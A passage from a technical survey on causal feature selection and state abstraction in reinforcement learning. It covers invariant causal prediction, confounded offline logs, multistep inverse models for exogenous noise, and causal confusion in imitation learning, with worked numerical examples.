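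One of the two repairs in Lyle's thesis is to allow interventions on the reward's causes during training only. Suppose a third environment, C, raises the variance of X₁ to 4 and leaves that of ε₂ at 1. With no predictors, the error variance in C is 5, so the empty set fails. ICP then returns {X₁}, the only set left. Environment C does not belong to the block MDP family, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the selected variables no longer give a bisimulation across all the environments. The robot can still use C to help identify the variables, then learn its values in environments that do belong to the family.

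This repair requires someone to disturb the soap dispenser on purpose and record it. Using ICP to find the causes of the soap level means leaving out the data in which a person interfered with the soap. Pfister and colleagues therefore say that applying ICP to one variable after another requires knowing when each intervention happened and which variables it affected directly. Applying ICP to a single target does not require this record.

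The other repair keeps the training environments inside the family and changes the last step of ICP to return the largest passing set instead of the variables that all passing sets share. Lyle requires a do-intervention on every variable that is not an ancestor of the reward. The table has only a noise intervention on X₂, but that is enough for the new rule to give the right answer, {X₁}.

But taken literally, the rule can fail in the setting for which the thesis proposes it. Suppose X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁ instead of a consequence of Y. X₂ then adds nothing once X₁ is known, so a regression on both gives X₂ a weight of zero in every environment. The pair {X₁, X₂} passes and is the largest set, so the rule selects it. The rule would also select all three variables in MISA's own three-variable test, where they passed together. It needs the condition that every variable in the set has a nonzero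 weight, which Pfister and colleagues include in their definition of an invariant set.

Even with that condition, the new rule fails in a case where the original rule works. When only X₁ varied, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both passed, and both variables had nonzero weights. The new rule then picks the larger set, which includes the consequence X₂, while the original rule correctly returns {X₁}. Choosing between the rules requires knowing which variables the environments disturbed.

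The two rules also fail differently when data are scarce and almost every set passes. The original rule returns no variables, so the robot has no inputs. The largest-set rule tends to return too many, at worst all the inputs the robot started with. The second failure seems preferable for a feature filter, but the largest-set rule lacks ICP's guarantee that, with probability 1 − α, every selected variable is a cause.

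### What time order gives a learner

In Lyle's umbrella example, an agent that watches events unfold sees the rain come before the umbrellas. Order alone is not quite enough to show which causes which, because rain tends to last, so open umbrellas also predict rain a minute later. The learner has to check whether umbrellas still help to predict later rain once it knows whether it is raining now. They don't, but current rain does help to predict umbrellas. This check would fail if clouds were not recorded and people opened their umbrellas when the sky darkened, because umbrellas would then come before the rain and predict it without causing it.

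When there are no hidden causes of this kind, time order may remove the need for several environments. Let the target Z be the reward or the next value of some variable, and suppose it is a linear function of the current inputs x plus new noise:

Z = β · x + ε.

The noise arises after x, and with full observation it is independent of x. With unlimited data, the regression weights are therefore

Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, Z) = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x) β = β.

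Every input that is not a parent of Z has a weight of exactly zero. The derivation uses one environment and no labels. It requires only that the inputs' covariance matrix, Cov(x), has an inverse, meaning that no input is constant or an exact linear combination of the others.

The three-variable system that Zhang and colleagues used to test MISA meets these conditions. In a single undisturbed environment, regressing the reward on all three variables gives weights of 1, 1 and 0. Regressing the next value of x₁ on them gives 1, 0 and 0, and regressing the next value of x₂ gives 0, 1 and 0. These three regressions find every link the search needs. MISA ran ICP on the same three targets, testing eight subsets of the variables for each, and found no parents for two of the targets.

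Pfister and colleagues say the same about time series: without same-step effects, ordinary regression can find the causes. Wang and colleagues prove a version that does not need linearity. Under full observation, one-step effects, independent next values and no exact cancellations, a single test per pair of variables settles whether xᵢ affects the next value of xⱼ. It compares predictions made with and without xᵢ, using the conditional mutual information

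CMI = E[ log ( p(xⱼ′ | x, a) / p(xⱼ′ | x without xᵢ, a) ) ].

CDL draws an arrow from xᵢ to xⱼ if hiding xᵢ worsens its predictions of xⱼ by more than a small threshold. It trains one network per target variable and masks different inputs, which avoids training a separate network for every pair. In some complex simulated environments, the accuracy of models that used every variable fell by 60–90% on unseen states, while CDL's stayed about the same. These simulations gave CDL a list of state variables, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work with camera images.

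Theorem 1 also assumes that every variable is observed and that effects take one time step. In the ideal linear case, MISA's main contribution is therefore the idea of working back from the reward through all its ancestors, and ICP is an indirect way to do this.

### What several environments still add

The argument requires enough varied data, which real datasets often lack. If a feature never changes, or if two sensors always agree, the regression has no unique solution. Only new data in which the feature changes or the sensors disagree can help.

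Close agreement between a spurious feature and the true cause is nearly as bad as perfect agreement. If their correlation is 0.99, estimating the spurious feature's weight to a given precision takes about 50 times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated, and at 0.999 it takes about 500 times as much. This largely reconciles the regression argument with Lyle's conclusion that one environment is generally not enough.

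With finite data, the weight on a non-parent is never exactly zero. In the three-variable system, if a model is fitted to 1,000 independent samples from the second step to predict the next value of x₂, the typical error in the weight on x₃ is about 0.026. Fixing x₃ at 1,000 in a new environment would then shift the prediction by about 26. A significance test that sets such weights to zero would prevent this without any labels. But an environment that raises the noise variance of x₃ from 1 to 100 would also help, because it would make the estimate of the weight about eight times more precise for the same number of samples.

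Rare events cause a similar problem for CDL. Suppose scrubbing a dirty plate works with probability 0.9 with soap and never without it. If soap is present half the time, the conditional mutual information between soap and success is 0.53. If soap is missing in only one case in a thousand, that value falls to 0.002, and with most thresholds CDL would wrongly treat soap as irrelevant. Collecting data in a kitchen that often runs out of soap would prevent this mistake.

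The argument fails when measurements are noisy. Suppose the reward equals a hidden quantity s with variance 1. One input is a sensor that reads s plus noise of variance 0.01, and another is a noise-free copy of s. A regression in this environment gives the copy a weight of 1 and the sensor a weight of 0. If the copy is doubled in a second environment, its weight there is 1/2, so an invariance test rejects every set of inputs that includes the copy. MISA's CartPole experiment is essentially this situation, which is the best case for using several environments.

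The noisy sensor is not exactly invariant either. ICP can reject the empty set only if the variance of s differs between the two environments, and that difference also changes the best weight on the sensor. If the variance of s is 4 in the second environment, the weight changes from 0.990 to 0.998. ICP will not detect this change in a small sample, but it will in a large enough one, and it will then reject the sensor too.

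### What state abstraction has to observe

Unlike the causal method, bisimulation works with any description of the state and needs no environment labels. However, it compares what happens after every action in every state, so it needs data with broader coverage.

| What the data have to provide | ICP, repeated back from the reward | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that are separate causal variables | yes | no |
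| Next values that are independent given the present | yes | no |
| Observations that reveal the hidden state | yes | yes |
| Environment labels | yes, except in the sequential version | no |
| Environments that disturb the reward's causes | yes, under the original rule | no |
| Every action tried in every state | no, if relations are linear | yes |

The last row can matter more than all the others. Ten yes-or-no variables and two actions give 2,048 combinations of state and action. A bisimulation learner that treats states as unrelated has to try each combination, usually many times. A linear model of one target has only a dozen weights, and it can make predictions for combinations that never occurred. If the true relation is not linear, those predictions may be wrong, and the learner can't detect the error from the data it has.

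Neither approach works when the same observation can come from two hidden states. The groups in a learned abstraction then depend on how often each state produced that observation in training, and those frequencies can change in the next kitchen.

### Methods that start with the answer

Several recent methods avoid these requirements by assuming a known causal structure. In their CartPole tests, da Costa Cunha and colleagues gave CausalPPO only the four usual variables. PPO, a standard algorithm, also received eight extra variables that carried information about the best action during training but were pure noise in the test. The table gives average returns, where 500 is the maximum.

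| Version of CartPole | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test | PPO, training | PPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Longer pole | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Heavier pole | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

With the heavy pole, PPO did much better in training with the shortcuts than CausalPPO did without them, so a learner would not find the right four variables by maximising training reward. To search for those four variables, ICP would have to test up to 4,096 subsets of the twelve inputs for each target.

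Another algorithm from the same survey, CAE-PPO, deals with a hidden variable U that determines the best behaviour in each episode. It estimates U from the episode's history by combining signals that are each only 55–65% accurate, and performs about as well as an agent that is given U. But the published algorithm trains its estimator on the true values of U, so someone has to observe U during training.

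In *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL*, Xu, Maasch and Gan start from a causal graph of the recorded variables over time and give a procedure for building the smallest state that contains everything needed to predict what comes next. This addresses the missing velocities in CartPole, provided that the graph is correct. That assumption can be reasonable when engineers understand the physics of the machine, but it is much less reasonable for a camera in an unfamiliar kitchen.

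### Hidden causes in logged data

The time-order argument also fails when something unrecorded influenced both the logged actions and the reward. Suppose a robot learns from a log of a person washing dishes. Half of the plates that look clean have a greasy film that the person can feel but the camera doesn't record. The person shelves every grease-free plate and, by mistake, one in ten of the greasy ones, and scrubs the rest. The reward for shelving is 1 if the plate is grease-free and 0 if it is greasy.

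In the log, shelving a clean-looking plate succeeds 91% of the time, but a robot that shelved every clean-looking plate would succeed 50% of the time. Scrubbing once and then shelving would be better, earning 0.855 on average. A learner that used the 91% figure would still choose to shelve immediately, because with γ = 0.9 any policy that scrubs first earns at most 0.9.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the two quantities side by side, with u for the hidden cause:

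E[R | s, a] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a), summed over u

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s), summed over u.

The first describes the log, and the second describes what the robot would earn. They differ because the human's choice to shelve a plate is evidence that it has no grease. Feature selection does not correct this. ICP would be right to select the action, because it does cause the reward, but the estimated effect would still be wrong. If the humans in ten kitchens all behave alike, the misleading relation is also invariant across them. A state abstraction built from the log would give the same 91%.

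Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that this is mainly a problem for offline learning, where an agent learns from someone else's records. An agent that acts for itself chooses actions from its own inputs, so the relations it observes are already causal. Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, specify that the problem arises when the learner could not carry out the policy that produced the data. The robot has no sense of touch, so it could not have followed the human's policy. A log from another robot with the same camera would not have this problem.

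Many offline methods assume that no such hidden causes exist. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) calls this assumption fragile, because the agent that produced the data may have had different sensors. In its example, an agent trained on partial observations performed less than half as well as one that saw the complete state, and adding good logged data did not help. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) adds that recording every relevant factor can be too expensive or impossible.

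One remedy is to record a proxy, a variable that correlates with the hidden cause but doesn't itself affect the outcome. Suppose a scale under the plate detects grease by its weight and is right 90% of the time. Averaging the logged success rates over the scale's two readings lowers the estimated success rate of shelving every plate from 91% to 76%, still above the true 50%. The proxy improves the robot's decisions more than its estimates. When the scale indicates grease, the logged success rate of shelving is only 53%, so the robot would scrub those plates and shelve the others, which is the right policy.

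The scale reading does not cause the reward, so a filter that keeps only causes would discard it. The reading is still relevant, because dropping it lowers the best return the robot can achieve. Removing all inputs that are not causes is safe only when the remaining inputs reveal the state.

PACE, a proxy method from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, earned 65% more reward than policies without the proxy in simulated dosing, pricing and advertising tasks. It also cut the error in estimated policy values from 0.39 to 0.20. Its policy learns by imitating the logged actions, so the extra reward shows that an imitator benefits from seeing the proxy but is weaker evidence that the causal adjustment works.

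Without a proxy, the log can still give a range. The human shelved 50% of the clean-looking plates successfully and 5% unsuccessfully. The other 45% might all have been greasy or all grease-free, so shelving everything would earn between 0.50 and 0.95. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an analyst can narrow such a range by assuming a limit on the hidden cause's influence. If the analyst assumes that the human was at most twice as likely to shelve one type of plate as the other, the range shrinks to 0.83–0.95. This range excludes the true value because the human was ten times as likely to shelve a grease-free plate as a greasy one. Nothing in the log would reveal the mistake, but shelving 20 clean-looking plates chosen at random probably would, since about 10 would succeed instead of the 18 expected from the log.

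## Separating features the agent's actions can change from those they cannot

A robot that chooses its own actions avoids the problem of the greasy plates, because nothing outside its inputs influenced its choices. Each action is also an intervention, so the robot can learn which features it affects. Features that never respond to its actions may be noise. Several methods use this to separate features the robot can change, such as the plate, from those it cannot, such as the television. They do so without labelled environments, and most don't need a reward either.

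### Recovering an action from its effects

An inverse model predicts which action the agent took, given the observations before and after it. These observations first pass through an encoder φ, and training the two together pushes φ to keep information that helps predict the action.

Exogenous noise does not help. In an exogenous block MDP, the task state s responds to actions and the noise ξ evolves by itself. If the policy π that gathers the data depends only on s, Bayes' rule gives

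P(a | x, x′) = π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a) / Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, b), summed over actions b.

The probability of the next noise state, T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ), multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Suppose a robot in the four-state kitchen washes or waits with equal probability. If dirty dishes become clean, the probability that it washed is 1. If they stay dirty, the probability is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Both probabilities are the same whatever the television shows.

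Methods that predict future observations, by contrast, tend to keep features the agent can't change, because those features help with prediction. Efroni and colleagues give the example of HOMER, an earlier algorithm that learns to distinguish real transitions from made-up ones. In their pond example, the ducks' positions help it do this, so HOMER can end up with a separate abstract state for each arrangement of ducks. Bisimulation has the opposite problem of merging too many states. It merges all of them until the robot finds its first reward, so it doesn't help the robot explore.

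The cancellation fails if the robot's behaviour depends on the noise. If the robot washes dishes only during the news, what is on television helps predict when it washes, so the encoder can learn to keep that information. Having the robot act at random during data collection prevents this.

### Why one step is not enough

An encoder can preserve enough information to recover every action and still merge states that the agent needs to distinguish. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered squares, one square left or right per step, and the encoder keeps only the remainder when the square's number is divided by 3. A move to the right changes the remainder from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0, and a move to the left does the reverse. A one-step inverse model can therefore identify every move using only three codes, however long the corridor is. But squares 0 and 3 share a code, so a robot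 sent to fetch something from square 0 may stop at square 3.

Predicting the first of three moves exposes the merger. A robot that gets from square 0 to square 3 in three moves must have started by going right, and one that gets from 3 to 0 must have started by going left. With the merged code, the model receives the same inputs in both cases. If all moves are random, the full position allows it to guess the first move correctly 75% of the time:

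- A quarter of the time, the robot has moved three squares in one direction, and the first move is certain.
- Otherwise it has moved one square, and two of its three moves went in that direction, so the best guess is right two times out of three.

With remainders, displacements of +3 and −3 look alike, so the model can only guess in those cases, and its accuracy falls to 62.5%.

A gap of three moves between the two observations is not always enough. A representation that keeps only the remainder of the agent's position after division by 5 passes every test of up to four moves but fails at five. A longer corridor therefore needs a longer gap.

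### Predicting the whole path

Efroni and colleagues use the longest possible gap, from the start of the episode to the current step. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), looks for one sequence of actions, or path, to each task state. For each step of the episode, it does the following:

1. Extend every path kept so far by each possible action.
2. Run many episodes, each along one of these paths chosen at random, and record the final observation.
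3. Train a classifier to guess the path from that observation.
4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probabilities, drop one of them, because both lead to the same task state.

In the corridor, left–right and right–left both return the robot to its starting square. The classifier can't distinguish them, so PPE keeps only one of them, plus left–left and right–right. Extending these three paths by one step gives six paths, of which PPE keeps four. The number of possible paths doubles with every step, but the number PPE keeps grows by only one.

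With high probability, PPE finds a path to every reachable task state using a number of episodes of order

(SA)² H log(|F| / δ),

where S is the number of task states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, |F| the number of classifiers it can choose from and δ the allowed chance of failure. The number of noise states does not appear, although more complicated images may require a larger F. For two task states, two actions, ten-step episodes, a million classifiers and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula for the sample size gives about 5,200 episodes per step, whether the television has ten scenes or a million.

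The guarantee holds only if the task state changes almost deterministically and starts from nearly the same place each time. In this example, the chance of an unexpected transition can be at most 1/(4SH), or 1.25%, so the guarantee does not cover washing that fails 10% of the time.

### AC-State and two counterexamples

PPE also learns a separate encoder for each time step. AC-State, the method that Lamb and colleagues introduced in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, learns a single encoder from one long run of experience. Its loss is the average of

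−log f(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

over the data and over gaps k from 1 to D, where f is the inverse model. D is the diameter, the largest number of steps that the robot ever needs to get from one task state to another by the shortest route. An encoder that also records the television can reach the same loss, so AC-State picks the encoder with the fewest codes among those that minimise it.

Lamb and colleagues claimed that this encoder recovers the task state if the task dynamics are deterministic, data is unlimited and the agent follows a suitable policy, such as acting at random. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, by Levine, Stone and Zhang, shows that the claim is false in two kinds of case.

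In some tasks, D steps are too few. One of the paper's examples amounts to a robot that leaves its dock on either a long round trip, dock → b → c → dock, or a short one, dock → d → dock. The diameter is 3, because getting from b to d takes three steps. The robot has a choice only at the dock. Within three steps of leaving it, the robot can be at c only after two steps and at d only after one or three. AC-State is given the gap k, so with gaps of up to three it can merge c and d. Four steps after leaving the dock, the difference matters, because a robot at c took the short trip first and a robot at d took the long one.

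Levine, Stone and Zhang prove that if two states can be separated using some gap, they can be separated using one of at most 2D² + D steps, where D is the diameter. This bound is 21 steps for a diameter of 3 and 171 for a diameter of 9. They also construct tasks on which AC-State fails for any maximum gap below roughly D²/2, so much shorter gaps are not enough in general.

In other tasks, no gap is long enough for AC-State to separate every position. Suppose the corridor has only four squares, 0 to 3, and a robot at either end bounces back to the neighbouring square whatever its command. The robot alternates between odd and even squares, so from a given start it can never reach squares 0 and 3 in the same number of moves. The start and the number of moves therefore determine which end is possible, and AC-State doesn't need to distinguish the ends to infer the first command. When the robot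 starts at an end, its first command has no effect, so AC-State can't recover that command whether or not it distinguishes the ends. The smallest encoder therefore merges them, which makes it impossible to predict from the encoding whether the robot's next square will be 1 or 2.

The repaired method, ACDF, uses the longer gaps and adds a forward loss,

−log g(φ(xₜ₊₁) | φ(xₜ), aₜ),

for predicting the next code from the current code and the action. In the four-square corridor, the merged end code leads to squares 1 and 2 equally often, which costs log 2, or 0.69, per visit. Giving each end its own code removes this cost. The forward loss would not work alone, because a constant code is perfectly predictable, but the inverse loss rules that out. Levine, Stone and Zhang prove that any encoder that minimises the combined loss correctly identifies a controllable state. Their proof assumes finitely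 many observations, data that cover all reachable combinations, and a policy that ignores the noise.

They also trained neural networks on images of nine mazes, with the agent in one and randomly moving distractors in the other eight. AC-State and ACDF both learned a usable encoder in all 20 runs. In a similar environment with periodic movement, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19.

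The paper calls these failures "edge cases". If the robot can stay put in even one state, for example because a corridor wall stops it, the odd–even pattern breaks and AC-State should then work with gaps of up to D. The pattern may persist for a machine that can never stand still.

### Sorting variables by their links to the action

Causal dynamics learning (CDL) applies the same idea to a list of named variables. Besides testing which variables help to predict which others, as described earlier, Wang and colleagues test which ones the action helps to predict. The resulting graph sorts the variables into three groups:

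- **Controllable** variables are descendants of the action. In the kitchen, these are the plate, the soap and the wet patch.
- **Action-relevant** variables are ancestors of controllable ones that the action does not affect, such as afternoon heat that bakes food onto the plate.
- **Action-irrelevant** variables are all the others, such as the television.

Writing c, r and i for the three groups, the transition probabilities factor as

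P(c′, r′, i′ | c, r, i, a) = p(c′ | c, r, a) · p(r′ | r) · p(i′ | r, i).

CDL drops i, and the remaining variables still form a Markov process because i appears in neither of the first two factors. The abstraction does not depend on a reward function, so a robot that learned it while opening one door can reuse it to open another.

The data limit how accurate the graph can be, so CDL uses a reward to guide its exploration. The reward is high when a model that uses every variable predicts better than one restricted to the arrows found so far, which suggests that an arrow is missing.

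Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulations in 2022. In the first, changing one object's colour changed the colours of others according to a hidden graph, and CDL classified 99–100% of the possible arrows correctly. In the second, a robot arm worked with three cubes, one of which it could move, while three markers drifted as distractors. CDL classified 90.2% of the 552 possible arrows correctly, making about 54 mistakes, while an earlier method that penalised the number of arrows scored 84.4%. CDL's exploration reward contributed little to its score, since choosing skills at random gave 89.1%. Despite its mistakes in the graph, CDL learned to lift and stack the cube from less experience than methods without an abstraction.

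Scrubbing affects the wet patch, so CDL keeps the patch even though it is spurious. An inverse model is even more likely to keep it, because the patch is evidence that the robot has just scrubbed. Causal bisimulation modelling, CDL's main successor, can drop the patch once it has learned what affects the reward.

### What the agent cannot change may still matter

A robot waiting at a traffic light cannot change the light. Suppose the light is green half the time, and crossing earns 1 on green and −10 on red, while waiting earns 0. A robot that sees the light crosses only on green and averages 0.5 per step. Without seeing the light, it would average −4.5 by crossing, so its best policy is to always wait. If the light affects only the reward and not the robot's movement, an inverse model does not need it to infer the robot's action, and CDL classifies it as action-irrelevant.

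Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their abstraction works for tasks whose reward depends only on controllable and action-relevant variables. They give opening a door when the clock shows 1 pm as an example of a task it can't handle. They assume that such tasks are uncommon, which is false for driving, though it may be true for moving cubes around a table.

The table shows what each approach does with five features in the ideal case.

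| Feature | Multistep inverse model | CDL | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the plate | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Wet patch left by scrubbing | keeps | keeps | drops |
| Heat that bakes food onto the plate | keeps if it helps to recover actions | keeps | keeps |
| Traffic light that affects only reward | drops | drops | keeps |
| Television | drops | drops | drops |

In business, customer demand is a common example of a feature the agent's actions cannot change. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that methods which filter out the exogenous process can produce suboptimal policies. Suppose a shop can sell either 0 or 10 cakes a day, and each day's demand matches the previous day's with probability 0.9. Each cake sold earns 3, and each unsold cake costs 1. If the shop bakes 10 cakes after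 a busy day and none after a quiet one, it makes an average profit of 13 a day, compared with 10 if it ignores the previous day's demand and always bakes 10.

The criticism is fair to anyone who takes "exogenous" to mean "safe to remove". It is less fair to Efroni and colleagues, because their definition of noise excludes anything that influences the task state, s. Demand changes the stock, so under their definition it is part of s.

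An uncontrollable feature can affect reward and still be irrelevant. If the café's owner pays the robot a bonus of 5 whenever the local football team wins, every policy receives the same bonus on average. In general, if the reward is a sum R(s, a) + R_ξ(ξ), where s and the actions don't influence ξ and ξ doesn't influence them, then R_ξ(ξ) doesn't affect which policy is best. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, describe earlier work in which Trimponias and Dietterich find such a term and subtract it, which makes the effect of the agent's actions easier to see.

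*Denoised MDPs* (2022) builds this idea into a model for camera images. It sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects reward, and aims to keep only what meets both conditions. Its formal model also splits the reward into a sum, so it can discard the football bonus. It has to keep the traffic light, because the light's effect on reward depends on whether the robot crosses. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* notes the drawback that training requires a generative model of the whole observation, including the noise the method later discards.

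### Learning about a process that ignores the agent

Uncontrollable features that matter have to stay in the input, but they can be easy to learn about. A taxi, for example, observes the traffic whichever way it drives, so it doesn't need to explore to learn how traffic behaves.

Maran and colleagues study tasks in which the agent already knows how its actions affect the controllable part of the state, and only the uncontrollable part is unknown. Their first algorithm, ExAVI, counts how often each uncontrollable state follows each other one, combines the counts with the known dynamics, and always follows the policy that currently looks best. They measure its regret, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the main term is

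H² √(|Ξ| K) for ExAVI, and H² √(|Ξ| |S| A K) for UCBVI,

where |Ξ| and |S| are the numbers of uncontrollable and controllable states, and UCBVI is a standard algorithm that has to explore. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a regret of order √(|Ξ| K).

The experiments compared ExAVI and UCBVI on a version of Taxi in which traffic randomly blocks three points on the grid. Taxi has 500 controllable states and six actions, so ExAVI's main term is about 55 times smaller than UCBVI's. ExAVI reached a near-optimal policy within the first few episodes, while UCBVI needed thousands. Much of that lead arose because only ExAVI was given the rules for how the taxi moves.

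Liang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple method that estimates the exogenous process from past data and then plans as if the estimate were correct. Its regret is of order H² |Ξ| √K. This bound grows faster with the number of exogenous states than Maran and colleagues' bound, but Liang and colleagues extend the approach to continuous controllable states, such as the water level in a reservoir. They also show that if the effects of actions or the reward function are unknown, a method that never explores can keep losing reward at a constant rate forever.

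Both results still get worse if the television is left in the input. Combining eight traffic patterns with a thousand television scenes raises |Ξ| from 8 to 8,000. Maran and colleagues' main term then grows by a factor of 32, and Liang and colleagues' bound by a factor of 1,000.

### Videos without action labels

All the inverse models above rely on a record of actions, which most video lacks. Misra and colleagues proved in 2024 that learning the controllable state of an exogenous block MDP from such video is impossible in general, as recounted in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025). For example, if two robots move around in a video, nothing in it shows which one the learner will later control.

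Their solution is to compare videos of two agents that behave differently in the same place. Suppose agent A moves right half the time, and agent B does so three-quarters of the time. If both visit a square equally often, 40% of the right moves from it belong to A, and so do 67% of the left moves. The television plays the same programmes for both agents, so it says nothing about who made the video. The algorithm, CRAFT, uses this in three steps:

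1. Train a model to estimate, from two consecutive frames, the odds that they come from A's videos.
2. Starting from the known first state, group the videos by these odds. Each group corresponds to one possible next state.
3. Try to train a classifier to distinguish groups that came from different previous states. If it can't, they show the same state, so merge them. Then move on to the next pair of frames.

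Levine and colleagues prove that the amount of video CRAFT needs is polynomial in the relevant quantities and does not depend on the number of noise states. But the amount grows with 1/α⁴, where e^α is the minimum factor by which the agents' relative preferences between next states differ. In the example, A is equally likely to go either way and B prefers right by 3 to 1, so the factor is 3. The preferences must differ in every state, and CRAFT cannot separate left from right on a square where both agents behave alike.

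In a toy test, each observation had 128 bits, only one of which was the controllable state. CRAFT's encoders were 86.4% accurate with 500 videos per agent, 97.7% with 1,000, and above 99.9% with 5,000. A simpler method picked the bits that best identified the agent, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.1% as the data grew because it chose more decoy bits. Without a record of actions, CRAFT depends on knowing which agent made each video, which is a kind of environment label.

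Instead, robotics researchers often train one network to infer a "latent action" z from the current and next frames, and another to reconstruct the next frame from the current one and z. This resembles an inverse model, but the target is an image rather than an action, so the noise no longer cancels. The second network must reproduce the next television picture, and z is its only source of information about anything new in that picture. Lee and colleagues prove for linear networks that if the noise varies in every direction of the observation space, z depends on the next noise state in every solution that minimizes reconstruction error.

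They tested a nonlinear model on real robot footage and on edited copies in which a different robot body made the same movements. They computed z from an original current frame and an edited next frame. If z had described only the movement, the model would have generated the original robot in its new position. Its output looked more like the edited robot. Image quality fell by 7.3 decibels when measured against the original next frame, about a fivefold increase in squared error. When measured against the edited frame, it was only 1.9 decibels below the model's normal result for edited footage.

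Lee and colleagues analyse two remedies. One computes z from one version of a movement and uses it to reconstruct another version with different noise, such as the same movement filmed from a second camera angle. The other also trains z to predict something that barely depends on the noise, such as the true action or the optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the image moved). For linear networks, they prove that predicting such a target with low error limits how much z can vary with the noise. Both remedies improved control in simulated tasks with distracting backgrounds, but they need paired footage, some action labels or a reliable flow estimator.

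### When the expert responds to the noise

Nearly all of these guarantees assume that whoever produced the data ignored the noise. But a skilled person may respond to it, for example by choosing which of two equally dirty plates to wash first based on the television programme. Levine and colleagues add that when an expert pays attention to an uncontrollable feature, this can be a useful sign that the feature affects reward.

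Copying such habits can require a much more complex model than matching the expert's return. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, construct a family of exogenous block MDPs in which any set of policies that includes every possible expert must be exponentially large. Yet the experts' value functions, which give the expected return of each action, all fit in a single two-dimensional class, because the noise affects neither the rewards nor the task state.

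This advantage depends on being able to query the expert. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, acts in the environment and queries the expert for the action it would take in the states OVI reaches. The number of queries it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and does not depend on the number of candidate policies. They also prove that in some two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, any learner that has only recorded demonstrations needs a number of them proportional to the number of states.

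## Spurious cues in imitation, learned rewards and language-model agents

Demonstrations can mislead a learner even when the expert ignores every irrelevant feature, because the expert's actions show up in the learner's inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to predict a human driver's actions from camera images, a method called behavioural cloning. The images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded actions well, but it drives badly. A network trained with the dashboard masked drives well.

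Some made-up numbers show why a learner would rely on the light instead of the pedestrian. Suppose the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is ahead, and repeats the previous step's action 95% of the time. The light in each image shows whether the brake was on at the previous step. Pedestrians are harder to recognise than the light, so suppose the network is right about whether one is ahead only 90% of the time. If the light is on and the network detects no pedestrian, the odds that the driver is braking are 0.95 × 0.1 to 0.05 × 0.9, or about 2 to 1. If the light is off and the network detects a pedestrian, the odds are about 2 to 1 against braking. The most accurate prediction therefore follows the light, whether or not the network detects a pedestrian. A car that drives by this rule and starts with the light off never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

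More demonstrations would not change these odds. Time order doesn't help either, for the same reason it failed with the noisy sensor and its noise-free copy.

A common symptom is that extra information makes the policy worse. de Haan and colleagues cite driving tests in a video game, where one network received the car's recent path and another did not. The network that received the path predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better) but had about twice as many collisions.

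### Finding the expert's reasons by intervening

As in invariant causal prediction, the candidates are all the subsets of the input features. The right subset contains the features the expert responds to. The repair proposed in 2019 has three steps:

1. Train one network to imitate the expert from any subset. For each training example, hide a random set of features and tell the network which ones are hidden.
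2. Try out subsets by running the resulting policies and recording their returns. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most.
3. Fit a linear model that gives each feature a weight for how much it helps, use the weights to choose the next subsets, and finally return the best one.

The linear model makes the search practical, because an input with 30 features needs only 30 weights and a constant.

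de Haan and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, after adding the previous action to the input as a decoy. Running policies recovered most of the lost performance on the control tasks within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked there, but not on the Atari games. The method needs separate variables, as causal selection does: when the researchers mixed the inputs of one task with a random rotation, its return after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

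Running policies also requires a reward, which imitation is often meant to avoid. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticises the method for its exponentially many graphs and simplified tests. That paper deals only with policies that copy the previous action. Because this spurious cue is known in advance, its own method can work from recordings alone. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies the starting state to decide which features to mask. It needs no expert queries or reward, and is tested on CartPole and a simple robot arm.

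Other methods get the missing information from people. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to pick up a coffee cup that is always beside a bowl, and may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. The human teacher knows that only the cup matters. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer the network towards the features that matter, which helps only if people look at what they are responding to.

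None of these repairs has become a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a robotics paper from November 2026, describes causal confusion as "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Its review found that each form of the problem had needed its own fix, and that nobody had shown any of those fixes to transfer to another form. The general alternative, querying the expert throughout training, requires a lot of expert effort. Some researchers reject the causal description and blame covariate shift, meaning that the learner's own actions take it to situations the expert rarely met. Both descriptions apply in the braking example, since relying on the light causes errors only once the network is driving.

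### The bookshelf test

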